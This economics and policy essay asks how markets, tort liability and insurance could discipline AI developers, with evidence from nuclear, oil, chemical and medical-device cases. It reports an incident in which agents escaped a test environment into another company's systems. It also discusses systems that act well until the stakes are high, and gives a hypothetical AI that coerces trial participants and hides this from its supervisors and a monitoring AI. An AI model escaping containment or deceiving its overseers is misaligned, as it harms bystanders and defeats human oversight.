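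### Nuclear plants in a competitive market

The best evidence that competition can be compatible with safety comes from nuclear power. From the late 1990s, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the commercial reactors in the United States to independent companies, which had to sell their electricity on competitive markets. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared the change in safety at the reactors that were sold with the change at the others. This difference-in-differences design cancels out any improvement common to both groups, such as one due to better equipment.

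Hausman found that safety had improved at the reactors that were sold. In a London School of Economics blog post about the study, she reports fewer unplanned power changes that indicated a malfunction, fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions by the regulator and less exposure of workers to radiation. The estimates were imprecise because such events are rare. Other researchers had found that the same sales raised generation by 10 percentage points, which might have been expected to create more opportunities for accidents.

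The likely reason is that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor makes an operating profit of $30 per megawatt-hour, each idle day costs its owner $720,000, before any repairs. A utility whose regulator let it recover its costs from customers bore less of that loss. The independent owner therefore had more reason to maintain the plant well, and good maintenance prevents accidents as well as outages.

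Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai challenged the result in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019). They corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods, and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect became insignificant when they left out 2008 and 2009 or used only data from before 2008. Hausman replied to their criticisms in *Comment* (2019). If Lei and Tsai are right, their result weakens the claim that competition made the plants safer, but it does not support the original fear that competition would make them less safe.

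The risk of a meltdown could not be measured directly, so Hausman had to assume that it rises and falls with the number of smaller incidents. She thinks that plants always need strict safety rules, because the law limits what their owners would pay after a catastrophe. The proposed mechanism also relies on a regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant, since the shutdown turns a safety problem into lost sales. An owner about to close a plant for good would lose less from a shutdown and might skip repairs.

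OpenAI faced no such threat of closure over its July incident. It stopped parts of its training for two weeks afterward, but it made that decision itself.

### AI buyers after the July break-in

Many failures of AI meet all four conditions. If a coding assistant deletes a customer's files, the customer notices, complains to colleagues and can try a competitor's product the same day. Developers have responded to such pressure. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that training models to produce fewer harmful or biased answers played an important part in making them commercially usable.

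In the July break-in at Hugging Face, by contrast, the victim was another company, and the models escaped from a research environment, where no buyer could have inspected their behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's risks to come mainly from deployment, when people put a system to use, and much less from development. If they are right, buyers would have a chance to reject a dangerous system before it did much damage. The break-in is only weak evidence against their view, because it did little harm.

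Switching developers was of limited use, because models from several developers entered outside companies' systems during tests in 2026. A customer who left one developer on principle might well have moved to another with the same problem. When developers are racing, customers who want the most capable model may also reward the company that spent the least time on precautions.

Good behaviour on minor tasks may not predict good behaviour on major ones. A robot that takes orders too literally will fail early, as in the paperclip example, but a system that can recognise a test might behave well until the stakes are high. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have shown some deceptive behaviour, but they treat it as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help developers detect it. If detection fails, buyers could learn little about the risk of a catastrophe from a long record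 of satisfied customers.

They also name an exception to their argument. A company could become so large that its eventual bankruptcy would be little consolation, because civilisation might collapse with it. Their example is an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes catastrophic data loss. They propose preventing such concentration, which is a matter for public policy more than for customers.

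Early figures showed no general move away from AI after the July break-in. Kahn reported that by August Anthropic's annualized revenue had risen by more than a third from $47 billion in May, to more than seven times its level at the end of 2025. The break-in was OpenAI's, so Anthropic's growth is equally compatible with customers being unconcerned and with customers leaving OpenAI for a rival they trusted more, which would be market discipline. Growth might also have been faster without the incident, and much of the increase probably came before July.

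Valuations are no more informative. Anthropic's dates from May, two months before the break-in, and a private company's valuation can stay unchanged for months whatever happens. Google's and Meta's shares trade every day, but their prices depend heavily on advertising, so a mishap in an AI test would have to be very serious to affect them noticeably.

These observations lack a comparison group. Hausman used the reactors that stayed with their utilities as a comparison, and Karpoff and his colleagues used the rest of the stock market. Testing whether customers punished OpenAI would require similar developers that had no incident and whose products changed in the same way over the same weeks. Several developers had incidents, so there may be no such group. Comparing OpenAI's sales before and after July would not settle the question either, because the company launched a version of ChatGPT for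 teenagers in August and some customers may have signed contracts that ran for months.

Anthropic's filing to go public in October 2026 should make the question easier to study. Once a company's shares trade, economists can measure how they move on the day it discloses an accident. Companies that sell shares to the public must also describe the main risks to investors, but lawyers write these descriptions partly to protect the company from shareholder lawsuits. A long list of risks is therefore weak evidence that investors have lowered the share price because of them, and even weaker evidence that the company has become more careful.

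### Can markets price extinction?

Share prices might give early warning of a catastrophe, since investors have money at stake. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) looked for such a warning in real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect to be much richer in the future, or to be dead, have less reason to save today. When people save less, there is less money to lend, so borrowers compete for it and the real rate rises.

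A standard formula puts this together:

r = ρ + γg + δ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth of consumption, γ is how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer, and δ is the yearly probability of extinction. With ρ at 1 per cent, γ at 1, growth of 2 per cent and no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 3 per cent. It would rise to 13 per cent if investors came to expect growth of 12 per cent, or if they expected growth of 2 per cent and a 10 per cent chance of extinction every year.

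Chow and colleagues propose using real interest rates to forecast when transformative AI will arrive, whether it turns out well or badly. In the online essay that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They reasoned that either transformative AI was still far off or markets were badly wrong about it.

A high interest rate could mean that investors expect extinction, but it could also mean that they expect unlimited abundance. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) calls these extremes "doom" and "bliss". An extra dollar is worth nothing in either case, because there is nobody left to spend it or because everybody already has everything. The paper's model gives the same asset prices for both, so an investor cannot tell from prices which one the market expects.

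A later version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around these dates, at some maturities by more than 0.1 percentage points on average, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

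Falling yields are the opposite of what growing fear of extinction should produce. In the simplest version of the model, the average release lowered the expected yearly probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.098 percentage points, or expected growth by about 0.049 points. But Andrews and Farboodi also describe other ways AI could push yields down even if investors were becoming more afraid. It may enrich wealthy households that save much of their income, or it may improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Björkegren's follow-up, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around those of open ones, which anyone can download.

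The level of interest rates is as hard to interpret as these short-term movements. A 2026 Reuters column linked a rise in long-term yields to the enormous investment in AI and to inflation caused by oil prices, neither of which is related to extinction.

Investors also have little reason to correct the price when the risk is extinction. In most markets, people who understand a risk better than others can profit by trading on it until the price reflects what they know. But somebody who is certain that the world will end in 2035 cannot collect on a bet that pays out after that. He could bet that bond prices will fall, but he would profit only if other investors came to share his fear before the end. Otherwise, his best plan is to borrow as much as he can and spend it, and banks limit how much they will lend him.

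Even if investors were perfectly informed, shares in the company that creates the danger would fall little more than shares in other companies. Suppose that shares in an AI developer and in a chain of bakeries both cost $100, and investors learn that there is a 20 per cent chance of AI killing everyone next year. Both shares fall to about $80. More generally, Andrews and Farboodi show that the relative price of two assets that pay out at the same time depends only on the futures in which payouts still have value. The developer loses $20 a share, so it has some reason to be careful. But this is the same private loss that produced the 50 per cent threshold earlier, and the bakeries' $20 loss is an externality.

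A rising risk of extinction could push AI shares down further than others if extinction is most likely in the futures where AI companies would otherwise have earned the most. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, a paper that AI agents wrote from an economist's outline, includes this effect. It mainly argues that people buy AI shares as insurance against losing their income to AI. In the paper, when a sudden leap in AI has a 1 per cent chance per period, this demand raises the price-dividend ratio of AI shares to roughly twice that of other shares. A higher risk of extinction narrows the gap, because investors cannot benefit from the insurance if they are dead. Chen's preface warns that another of the paper's propositions is wrong as written, but the reasoning here is simple enough that it does not depend on the paper. This reasoning also means that a high valuation may partly reflect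 fear of AI and does not prove that investors consider the technology safe.

However, that penalty falls on AI shares as a group. If one careless developer raises the risk of extinction, its careful competitors' shares fall too, and the careless developer may still gain from being first.

A pension fund that owns shares in thousands of companies should want more caution than a developer's founders do, because in a catastrophe it would lose its other investments as well as its stake in the developer. It may be able to use its votes to press for that caution, but when a few founders control a company's votes, even a large shareholder can do little more than sell. The fund would also be protecting its portfolio, which does not include the lives of eight billion people, most of whom own no shares.

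## Liability after harm

When a company pollutes, its share price falls mainly because investors expect courts and agencies to make it pay. Much of what looks like market discipline therefore depends on liability law, which Sacks also relies on to keep AI developers careful.

### How the prospect of paying produces care

Suppose a company is about to release an AI system that could do $100 million of damage to strangers. Without safety tests, the chance of this is 5 per cent. Tests costing $1 million reduce it to 2 per cent, and tests costing $3 million reduce it to 1 per cent. The cost of testing plus the expected damage is $5 million with no tests, $3 million with the cheaper tests and $4 million with the expensive ones, so the cheaper tests are best for society.

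Under strict liability, the company pays the whole total in each case, so it chooses the $1 million tests. Under negligence, if courts consider those tests reasonable, the company owes no damages if it runs them and expects to pay $5 million if it skips them, so it runs them under this rule too.

The remaining 2 per cent risk, an expected loss of $2 million, falls on the company under strict liability and on the strangers under negligence. Suppose the system would earn the company $2.5 million before these costs. Under negligence, the company would make a $1.5 million profit by releasing it, though society as a whole would lose $0.5 million. Under strict liability, the company would bear that loss itself, so it would drop the project.

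A strictly liable company also gains from any new precaution that cheaply reduces the remaining risk, even one that no court has heard of. Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, considers this a major advantage of strict liability for AI, because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. Under a negligence standard, a court can hardly fault a developer for not using a safety method that has yet to be invented.

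### What a plaintiff must prove

In an American negligence suit, the injured person must show that the developer owed her a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused a legally recognised injury. The duty is the easiest of these to show. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), frontier developers already owe this duty, because it is owed to everyone whom an activity foreseeably puts at risk, with or without a contract.

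The May 2024 article describes some cases in which a developer might plausibly have to pay. In one, researchers testing a model's abilities ask it to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and spreads to millions of machines. In another, a user tells a model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts. In a third, a developer releases a model without safeguards against misuse, and a criminal uses it to build a worm. The first case is fairly close to what happened at OpenAI two years after the article appeared.

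To prove carelessness, the plaintiff usually has to identify a reasonable step that would have prevented the injury, and courts do not accept "not building the system" as such a step. They give great weight to industry standards, which helps a careless developer if its competitors are careless too. Courts can still find a common practice careless, as in 1932, when an American court held tugboat owners liable for going to sea without radio receivers, although few tugs carried them. But a court needs experts to say what the industry should have done, and van der Merwe and colleagues point out that many leading AI researchers have close ties to AI companies.

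Causation can be even harder to prove. Someone whose bank login is stolen may never find out that the thief used AI, let alone which model. Even if she does, one company may have trained the model, another adapted it and a third run it.

When a criminal misuses a model, the developer can argue that it could not have foreseen the crime. Developers have weakened this defence by repeatedly warning the public about misuse, such as people using models to build weapons or take over computers. Some courts have nevertheless protected gun makers from suits over foreseeable misuse, and the liability of AI developers may vary from state to state.

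Under strict liability, the plaintiff would not have to prove that the defendant was careless. American courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town, but they rarely extend it to new activities and usually stop applying it once the maker has sold the dangerous object. It might therefore suit a laboratory experiment better than a model already sold to customers. Product liability, which Sacks favours, is partly strict and partly similar to negligence. In 2024 most of the few American courts to consider the question did not treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical one. Product liability suits the July break-in even less, because OpenAI had not sold the agents to anyone.

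### When the damage exceeds the company's worth

A plaintiff who proves everything still has to collect. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how judgment-proof injurers behave.

Consider a company worth $1 trillion that runs a 1 per cent risk each year of causing $5 trillion of harm. A precaution would halve the risk to 0.5 per cent. Each year it would be worth:

- to society: 0.5 per cent × $5 trillion = $25 billion
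- to the company: 0.5 per cent × $1 trillion = $5 billion

Any precaution that costs between $5 billion and $25 billion a year is worth taking, but the company does not take it. Higher damages would not help, because the company would still pay only $1 trillion if a court awarded $50 trillion.

The company may also take up activities it should avoid. Shavell's example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing losses in the billions. Even if the utility ran the plant with perfect care, it should not have built it if the remaining risk outweighed the value of the electricity.

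Shavell found that the shortage of care is less severe under negligence than under strict liability, which counts against the argument that AI's dangers call for strict liability. Under strict liability, taking the precaution reduces the company's expected payment from $10 billion a year to $5 billion. Under negligence, it reduces the expected payment from $10 billion to nothing if courts would require the precaution. The company would therefore spend up to $10 billion on it rather than $5 billion, which is still far less than the $25 billion it is worth. This advantage depends on courts knowing which precautions to require, and they may not know this for a new technology.

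*On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later paper, reaches the opposite ranking when precautions cost money, as AI testing does. A company that goes bankrupt would have lost the money it spent on precautions anyway, so under strict liability they effectively cost it slightly less than their price. If the risk of disaster is 1 per cent a year, however, that discount is only about 1 per cent.

### Oil wells and chemical plants

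A 2001 Texas law created an unusually good test of whether companies take more risk when bankruptcy protects them. It required oil and gas producers to post bonds, a form of insurance that would pay for environmental damage they could not cover. Each producer had to comply at its next annual licence renewal, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state regulator had assigned the renewal months, so producers could not choose when to comply. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) could therefore compare the output of producers that already had bonds with the output of those still waiting to renew.

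Many small producers left the market. According to Boomhower's online appendix, departures rose by 5 to 7 percentage points that year, from a base of about 10 per cent. Among the smallest fifth of firms, 28 per cent left, compared with 17 per cent the year before, while the rate among the largest fifth hardly changed. Larger firms with better environmental records took over most of the production. Insurers considered a driller's finances and safety record when setting its premium, and the drillers with the worst records left the market, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).

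The environmental record also improved. Departing firms had often left orphan wells, which nobody plugs because the owner has gone. The number of orphan wells per lease fell by 65 per cent, and violations of water protection rules fell by about 23 per cent. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas from a well, fell by about 69 per cent, or 51 per cent when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison.

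Blowouts are the closest of these events to a catastrophe, but the evidence on them is the weakest because it consists of statewide totals, which cannot show which firms became safer. The evidence on departures and orphan wells is much stronger. Liability for the damage existed before 2001, but small firms changed their behaviour when the state made them prove in advance that somebody would pay. That supports Shavell's theory, but it also means the remedy in Texas was an ex ante rule.

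Companies can also escape liability by selling a risky asset to a poorer company. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, studied sales of oil and gas wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas between 1992 and 2023. A typical well changed hands every 13 years, and old wells that produced little often went from rich firms to small ones with few assets. Wells that had recently changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged at the end. Plugging a well typically costs between $22,000 and $180,000, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks to smaller, undercapitalized firms* (2026). Some sales may have happened because the buyer could run an old well more cheaply, not because the seller wanted to escape liability.

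A large company can do something similar without selling anything, by putting the dangerous work into a subsidiary. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court limited when a parent company must pay to clean up an insolvent subsidiary's toxic site. Some regional courts already applied a similarly narrow rule, so the decision changed the law only in other parts of the country. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this difference to compare plants that released the same chemicals or belonged to the same parent.

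Toxic emissions into the ground rose by 5 to 9 per cent over the next five years at subsidiaries whose parent companies gained protection. The plants did not produce more or hire more people. They made 15 to 17 per cent fewer pollution-reducing changes to their production processes, and the rise in emissions was concentrated in subsidiaries that were less able to pay. Investors seem to have understood the case's value to parent companies, since shares in the most exposed ones gained about 1 per cent around the oral arguments.

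The effect is clear but fairly small. Even companies with new protection increased these emissions by less than a tenth, perhaps because other environmental rules still applied to them. The Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries* reports a much larger figure, 39 per cent more toxic emissions for each extra corporate layer. But this is an association, and companies may have put their dirtiest plants in the lowest layers to begin with.

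An AI developer could use the same structure. If the $1 trillion company moved its riskiest experiments into a subsidiary worth $1 billion, and courts did not hold the parent liable for the subsidiary's harms, the precaution worth $25 billion a year to society would be worth only $5 million a year to the subsidiary.

### What lawsuits did to medical implants

When one company cannot pay, injured people look for another that can, which can lead suppliers to leave the market. In the late 1980s, people with jaw implants made by Vitek began to suffer serious problems. Vitek filed for bankruptcy in 1990, and many of these patients sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied the polymer in the implants. Similar suits followed over silicone breast implants. Large suppliers earned little from implants of any kind, and many stopped selling materials to implant makers.

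Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured the effect on invention by comparing patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants so that a fall would not just reflect the failure of those products. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36 per cent relative to other devices. American firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which could buy materials elsewhere, so the loss of suppliers was probably the main cause. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, before counting any gain from fewer failures. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting recovered gradually after four or five years.

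AI has a similar supply chain, since many small companies build products on models from a few developers. If a start-up's medical chatbot injured patients and the start-up went bankrupt, the patients would probably sue the developer of the model. Developers might then refuse to serve medical companies. The comparison is imperfect because DuPont sold a standard material and had no say in how Vitek's implants worked, whereas a developer's training choices strongly influence how the chatbot behaves.

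In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024), Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading makers of medical devices from 1995 to 2020. During mass litigation over a type of device, the defendants introduced about 40 per cent fewer new products of that type. Launches recovered once the litigation ended, patenting did not fall, and devices launched afterward had fewer and less severe reported problems. Galasso and Luo do not conclude that liability generally holds back invention. Two earlier large studies, including one of their own, had found that greater liability went with more research or patenting on average, partly because companies also invent ways to avoid injuring people.

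This is a better result for liability than the implants case suggests, and part of the slowdown may be what the law intends, since a company with a faulty product ought to fix it before launching the next one. But the litigation typically lasted about seven years, which is longer than ChatGPT will have existed by the end of 2026.

### Charging for near misses

A court cannot collect $5 trillion from a company worth $1 trillion. Weil argues that a court can make the company pay earlier, when a smaller accident reveals that the company has been taking a catastrophic risk. He proposes combining strict liability with punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation, and scaling the punitive damages to the harm that could have happened.

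In his example, a company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its human supervisors and another AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying such a system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That is an expected loss of $2 billion, which is split among the 100 participants, so each receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

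The company's expected payment equals the full risk only if a system like this one is certain to be caught. If it would be caught one time in ten, the expected payment is $200 million, and the award would have to be $20 billion to make up for the nine times it isn't caught.

The same reasoning applies to the company that refused the $10 billion precaution. It would lose $1 trillion of its own in a disaster, but it would not be charged for the other $4 trillion of harm. At a risk of 1 per cent a year, that uncharged harm averages $40 billion a year. If a near miss reaches a court once every ten years on average, each one should therefore cost the company $400 billion. The precaution would halve the risk and so halve the award, which saves the company $20 billion a year on top of the original $5 billion. The company now gains $25 billion a year from the precaution, as much as society does,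 so it spends the $10 billion.

This works only if near misses are frequent enough. If one reached court every 25 years, the award would have to be $1 trillion, which is all the company has. If they were rarer, the company couldn't pay a large enough award. Weil accepts that his remedy works badly when near misses are unlikely, though he sees no strong reason to expect them to be. But a system that behaved well until it could do enormous damage would give no such warning.

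### Juries, secrets and the Constitution

Weil's rule requires someone to estimate the expected damage from a catastrophe that did not happen. Suppose Hugging Face had sued OpenAI under it. If the jury thought there had been a 1 per cent chance of $300 billion in damage, the punitive award would be $3 billion. If it thought the chance was one in a million, the award would be $300,000. An expert who shares Amodei's fears could plausibly testify for the higher figure, and one who shares Sacks's view of those fears could plausibly testify for the lower.

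Weil replies that every policy to reduce AI risk depends on some estimate of its size, and that a jury knows more than a regulator did beforehand because it has seen how a particular system failed. This is a good answer to the objection that only juries would be guessing, but a regulator can often manage with a rough estimate. If a safeguard is worth fifty times its cost, a tenfold error in the risk estimate doesn't change the decision to require it, but the same error would make a damages award ten times too high or too low.

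American law would also have to change. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which few plaintiffs could prove against an AI developer. A legislature could drop that requirement, but it could not so easily remove the constitutional limit on very large awards. The Supreme Court wrote in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process, and the ratio in the clinical trial is 200. Weil's proposal depends on courts following a 1993 case instead, in which the Court upheld a ratio of 526, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm than it did.

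Liability can make a company less willing to learn about its own risks. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that developers may avoid investigating or documenting dangers because a written record could help a plaintiff prove negligence. They suggest that a legislature could require such investigations, treat them as evidence of care, or replace negligence with strict liability for some risks. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but under Weil's proposal an internal memo recording a 0.2 per cent chance of catastrophe could still become the basis for a $2 billion award, so a duty to investigate would matter even more under his rule.

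Developers might also suppress warning signs without reducing the catastrophic risk. A company could train its systems to avoid only small, visible failures, or pay the victims of a near miss generously to settle in private. Weil would reduce the damages when the precautions that prevent a small accident would do little to prevent a large one. Companies would then have less reason to eliminate only the small failures, but the jury would have to make another difficult estimate.

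Dean Ball, a policy writer who helped draft the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, has broader doubts. He does not want judges and juries to decide highly technical questions, and he thinks lawyers would stretch any definition of critical harm to cover ordinary business. He also argues that research casts serious doubt on whether liability makes companies take precautions at all, and that contracts could settle many disputes better than tort law. Weil accepts contracts for harm to users but responds that they cannot help bystanders, who never agreed to one. Ball acknowledges that contracts do not deal with catastrophic harm.

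The research is less discouraging than Ball suggests, at least for pollution. Small Texas drillers and the subsidiaries of chemical companies both responded when their exposure to liability changed, and Akey and Appel cite earlier work that links strict liability to fewer environmental accidents. But those companies faced familiar risks and could estimate what a spill would cost them. An AI developer that thinks a catastrophe is impossible will not spend money to avoid being sued for one.

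This is one reason van der Merwe and colleagues give tort law a subsidiary role and would choose regulation over liability if they could have only one. Liability does not remove the unilateralist's curse, because it leaves each company to judge the danger for itself. Litigation is slow, as Marcus told the Senate, and most viable claims settle without producing a precedent. Judges sometimes limit liability for enormous losses because they consider full liability unfair. Harm to elections or public debate may never give anyone an injury to sue over.

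Weil answers the point about delay by arguing that if a legislature announces strict liability and punitive damages now, developers can respond before anyone has sued. He would add mandatory insurance to bring in a more cautious party when developers are overconfident. He also doubts that regulators could write adequate rules, because no known set of rules would make an arbitrarily capable system safe.

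His account still leaves gaps. A foreign developer might ignore an American judgment, and a company may be unable to protect its models from a hostile state, however large the damages it would face. Liability also doesn't cover the harm a company contributes to by adding to race pressure. For example, Meta might publish a model that Chinese laboratories learn from and use to catch up, and OpenAI might respond by releasing a system with less caution. If OpenAI's system then causes harm, no court will make Meta pay for its part in causing it.

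### The law in December 2026

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, will apply strict product liability to software, including AI, that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. The injured person must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* describes rules that let courts presume some of these and require companies to disclose more evidence. Reed Smith adds that a failure to provide security updates can count as a defect and that companies cannot exclude their liability by contract. People can claim for psychological harm and for property damage of any amount, according to Inside Privacy.

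Member states cannot make these rules stricter or more lenient, but they can keep separate claims based on fault or contract. They had until 9 December to write the directive into national law. By June about a third had published draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), so the details may be unclear in some countries for a while.

Europe has only partly made the choice that Sacks recommends. Constantin presents the directive as that choice, but the European Union's AI Act also imposes duties on developers before any harm occurs. The directive would also do little about an accident like the one in July, because a system that escapes from a test is not yet on the market and only natural persons can claim, not companies such as Hugging Face. Businesses have to rely on national law, and in February 2025 the European Commission announced it would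 withdraw a proposal to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove.

In the United States, the main suits concern harm to users. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June (*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Tech Policy Press, October 2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. It says it has strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

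These cases suit liability fairly well because the victims are identifiable, records of the conversations may exist, and OpenAI can afford to pay. A victory for the states would give developers a strong reason to protect vulnerable users, but it would not establish what a developer owes to strangers after an escape, or how a court should treat damage the developer cannot pay for.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is conducting its own inquiry. It subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI and reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026) that other AI companies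 had received similar demands. The commission is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices, which lets it act against a misleading safety claim before anybody is hurt but is harder to use against a company that describes its risks honestly.

Bills in Congress have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court. Hawley had proposed this approach at the 2023 hearing. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from many suits over errors that occur when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use AI, provided the developers publish specified information about their models and do not act recklessly.

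A conditional shield like this rewards companies for meeting a standard but gives them less reason to exceed it. Van der Merwe and colleagues fear that it could freeze safety practice while it is still unclear what works. Makers of medical devices already have a stronger shield. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of the riskiest devices blocks most state product liability claims over them, and Galasso and Luo found that suits over approved devices declined after the ruling. Sacks objects to this kind of approval process, one that supersedes product liability. Congress could also displace state liability law for AI without creating any approval process, which would leave people injured by a model with neither protection.

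## Insurance as a private regulator

A developer that buys liability insurance pays a premium now to cover harm it may cause later. The insurer then has its own money at stake in how the developer behaves, and it can examine that behaviour before anyone gets hurt. This appeals to people who want risks controlled before harm occurs but distrust regulatory agencies.

### How an insurer can reduce risk

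Suppose a company has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage to strangers, and safeguards costing $5 million a year would halve that chance. If the company is uninsured and able to pay for the damage, it installs the safeguards because they save it an average of $10 million a year. Once it has full cover at a fixed premium, the safeguards save it nothing, so it has a reason to drop them. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss.

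An insurer can restore the incentive in several ways:

1. It prices conduct. If it charges $20 million without the safeguards and $10 million with them, the company gains by spending the $5 million.
2. It inspects, because a discount for safeguards is pointless if the insurer cannot tell whether they are running.
3. It sets conditions, and may refuse to pay a claim if the company broke them.
4. It leaves part of the loss with the company. If the company must pay the first $600 million of any claim, the safeguards save it $6 million a year, so it keeps them even if nobody inspects.
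5. It refuses cover. If a law, a bank or a customer demands proof of insurance, a refusal can stop a project.

Insurers also influence public rules. Model building codes have no legal force until a state or city adopts them. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, most do so because insurers grade how strictly each community enforces its code and base their prices on the grades. American car insurers fund an institute that rates vehicle safety. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* recommends this arrangement for AI because insurers pay the claims and therefore want accurate ratings, whereas auditors hired by developers have no money at stake.

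An insurer wants to reduce claims, which does not always reduce harm. After some cyberattacks, insurers have supplied lawyers who kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the victim company, because a written report could become evidence of negligence. Trout (2026) describes this practice in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, although he favours insurance as a form of regulation. He thinks only disclosure laws and clearer rules on liability can stop it. Trout is responding to the legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in a way that makes developers safer.

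### Where insurance can improve on liability

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, published by Cristian Trout in December 2025, sets out the theory behind his position. If the prospect of liability already made a company take the right amount of care, insurance could only make it less careful. For insurance to reduce harm overall, which the paper calls a net regulatory effect, the company's incentives must already be distorted, and the insurer must be able to correct that distortion by more than the moral hazard that insurance adds.

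The paper finds several such distortions among frontier developers, besides the spillovers that discourage safety research. An AI accident as notorious as the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant would damage every developer's reputation, so each has a reason to leave prevention to the others. Young companies with optimistic founders tend to neglect rare disasters. An insurer that covered the whole industry would benefit from safety research whichever developer used it, and would have no stake in which developer won the race.

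Insurers' advantages as private regulators matter most for catastrophes that harm third parties. Customers exert little pressure to prevent these disasters, and overconfidence about them lasts longest because they have never happened. Insurers add less for product accidents and for small, frequent accidents. Insurance also helps less against deliberate harm, because insurers do not cover people for harm they cause on purpose.

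Premiums alone would not slow a race between developers. The paper concedes that if insurers only charged a price proportional to risk, a developer hoping to be first would face the same trade-off as before. Insurers would also have to impose a minimum safety standard on every developer.

Insurers would impose stricter standards if they stood to lose more. The paper estimates that any one company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover. In the earlier example, halving a 1 per cent yearly risk of a $5 trillion disaster was worth $25 billion a year to society but only $5 billion to the company. A perfectly priced $20 billion policy would cost $200 million a year at the higher risk and $100 million at the lower one, so it would raise the company's gain from $5 billion to only $5.1 billion. The insurer has good reason to insist on cheap precautions that an overconfident founder has overlooked,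 but not on a precaution that costs $10 billion.

The paper recommends that governments make developers insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single specialised insurer that the developers own together. It also recommends banning pure captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent, because a captive offers no independent opinion of the risk and its losses fall on the parent anyway. Its preferred liability rule requires no proof of fault, so that insurers spend money on preventing accidents instead of arguing about blame.

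Such a mandate would partly be a form of regulation. If a developer may not operate without cover, an insurer that refuses it blocks the release, as a public body could under an approval regime. The insurer does have a reason to avoid both kinds of mistake, since it pays claims if it is too lax and loses premiums if it is too strict. Trout has an interest in the question because he works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk, though he did the research before joining and the company did not fund it.

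### Cyberattacks, pandemics and terrorism

The paper's case studies cover cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear power and terrorism. Trout concludes that insurers price catastrophic risks quite well when they know they are covering them.

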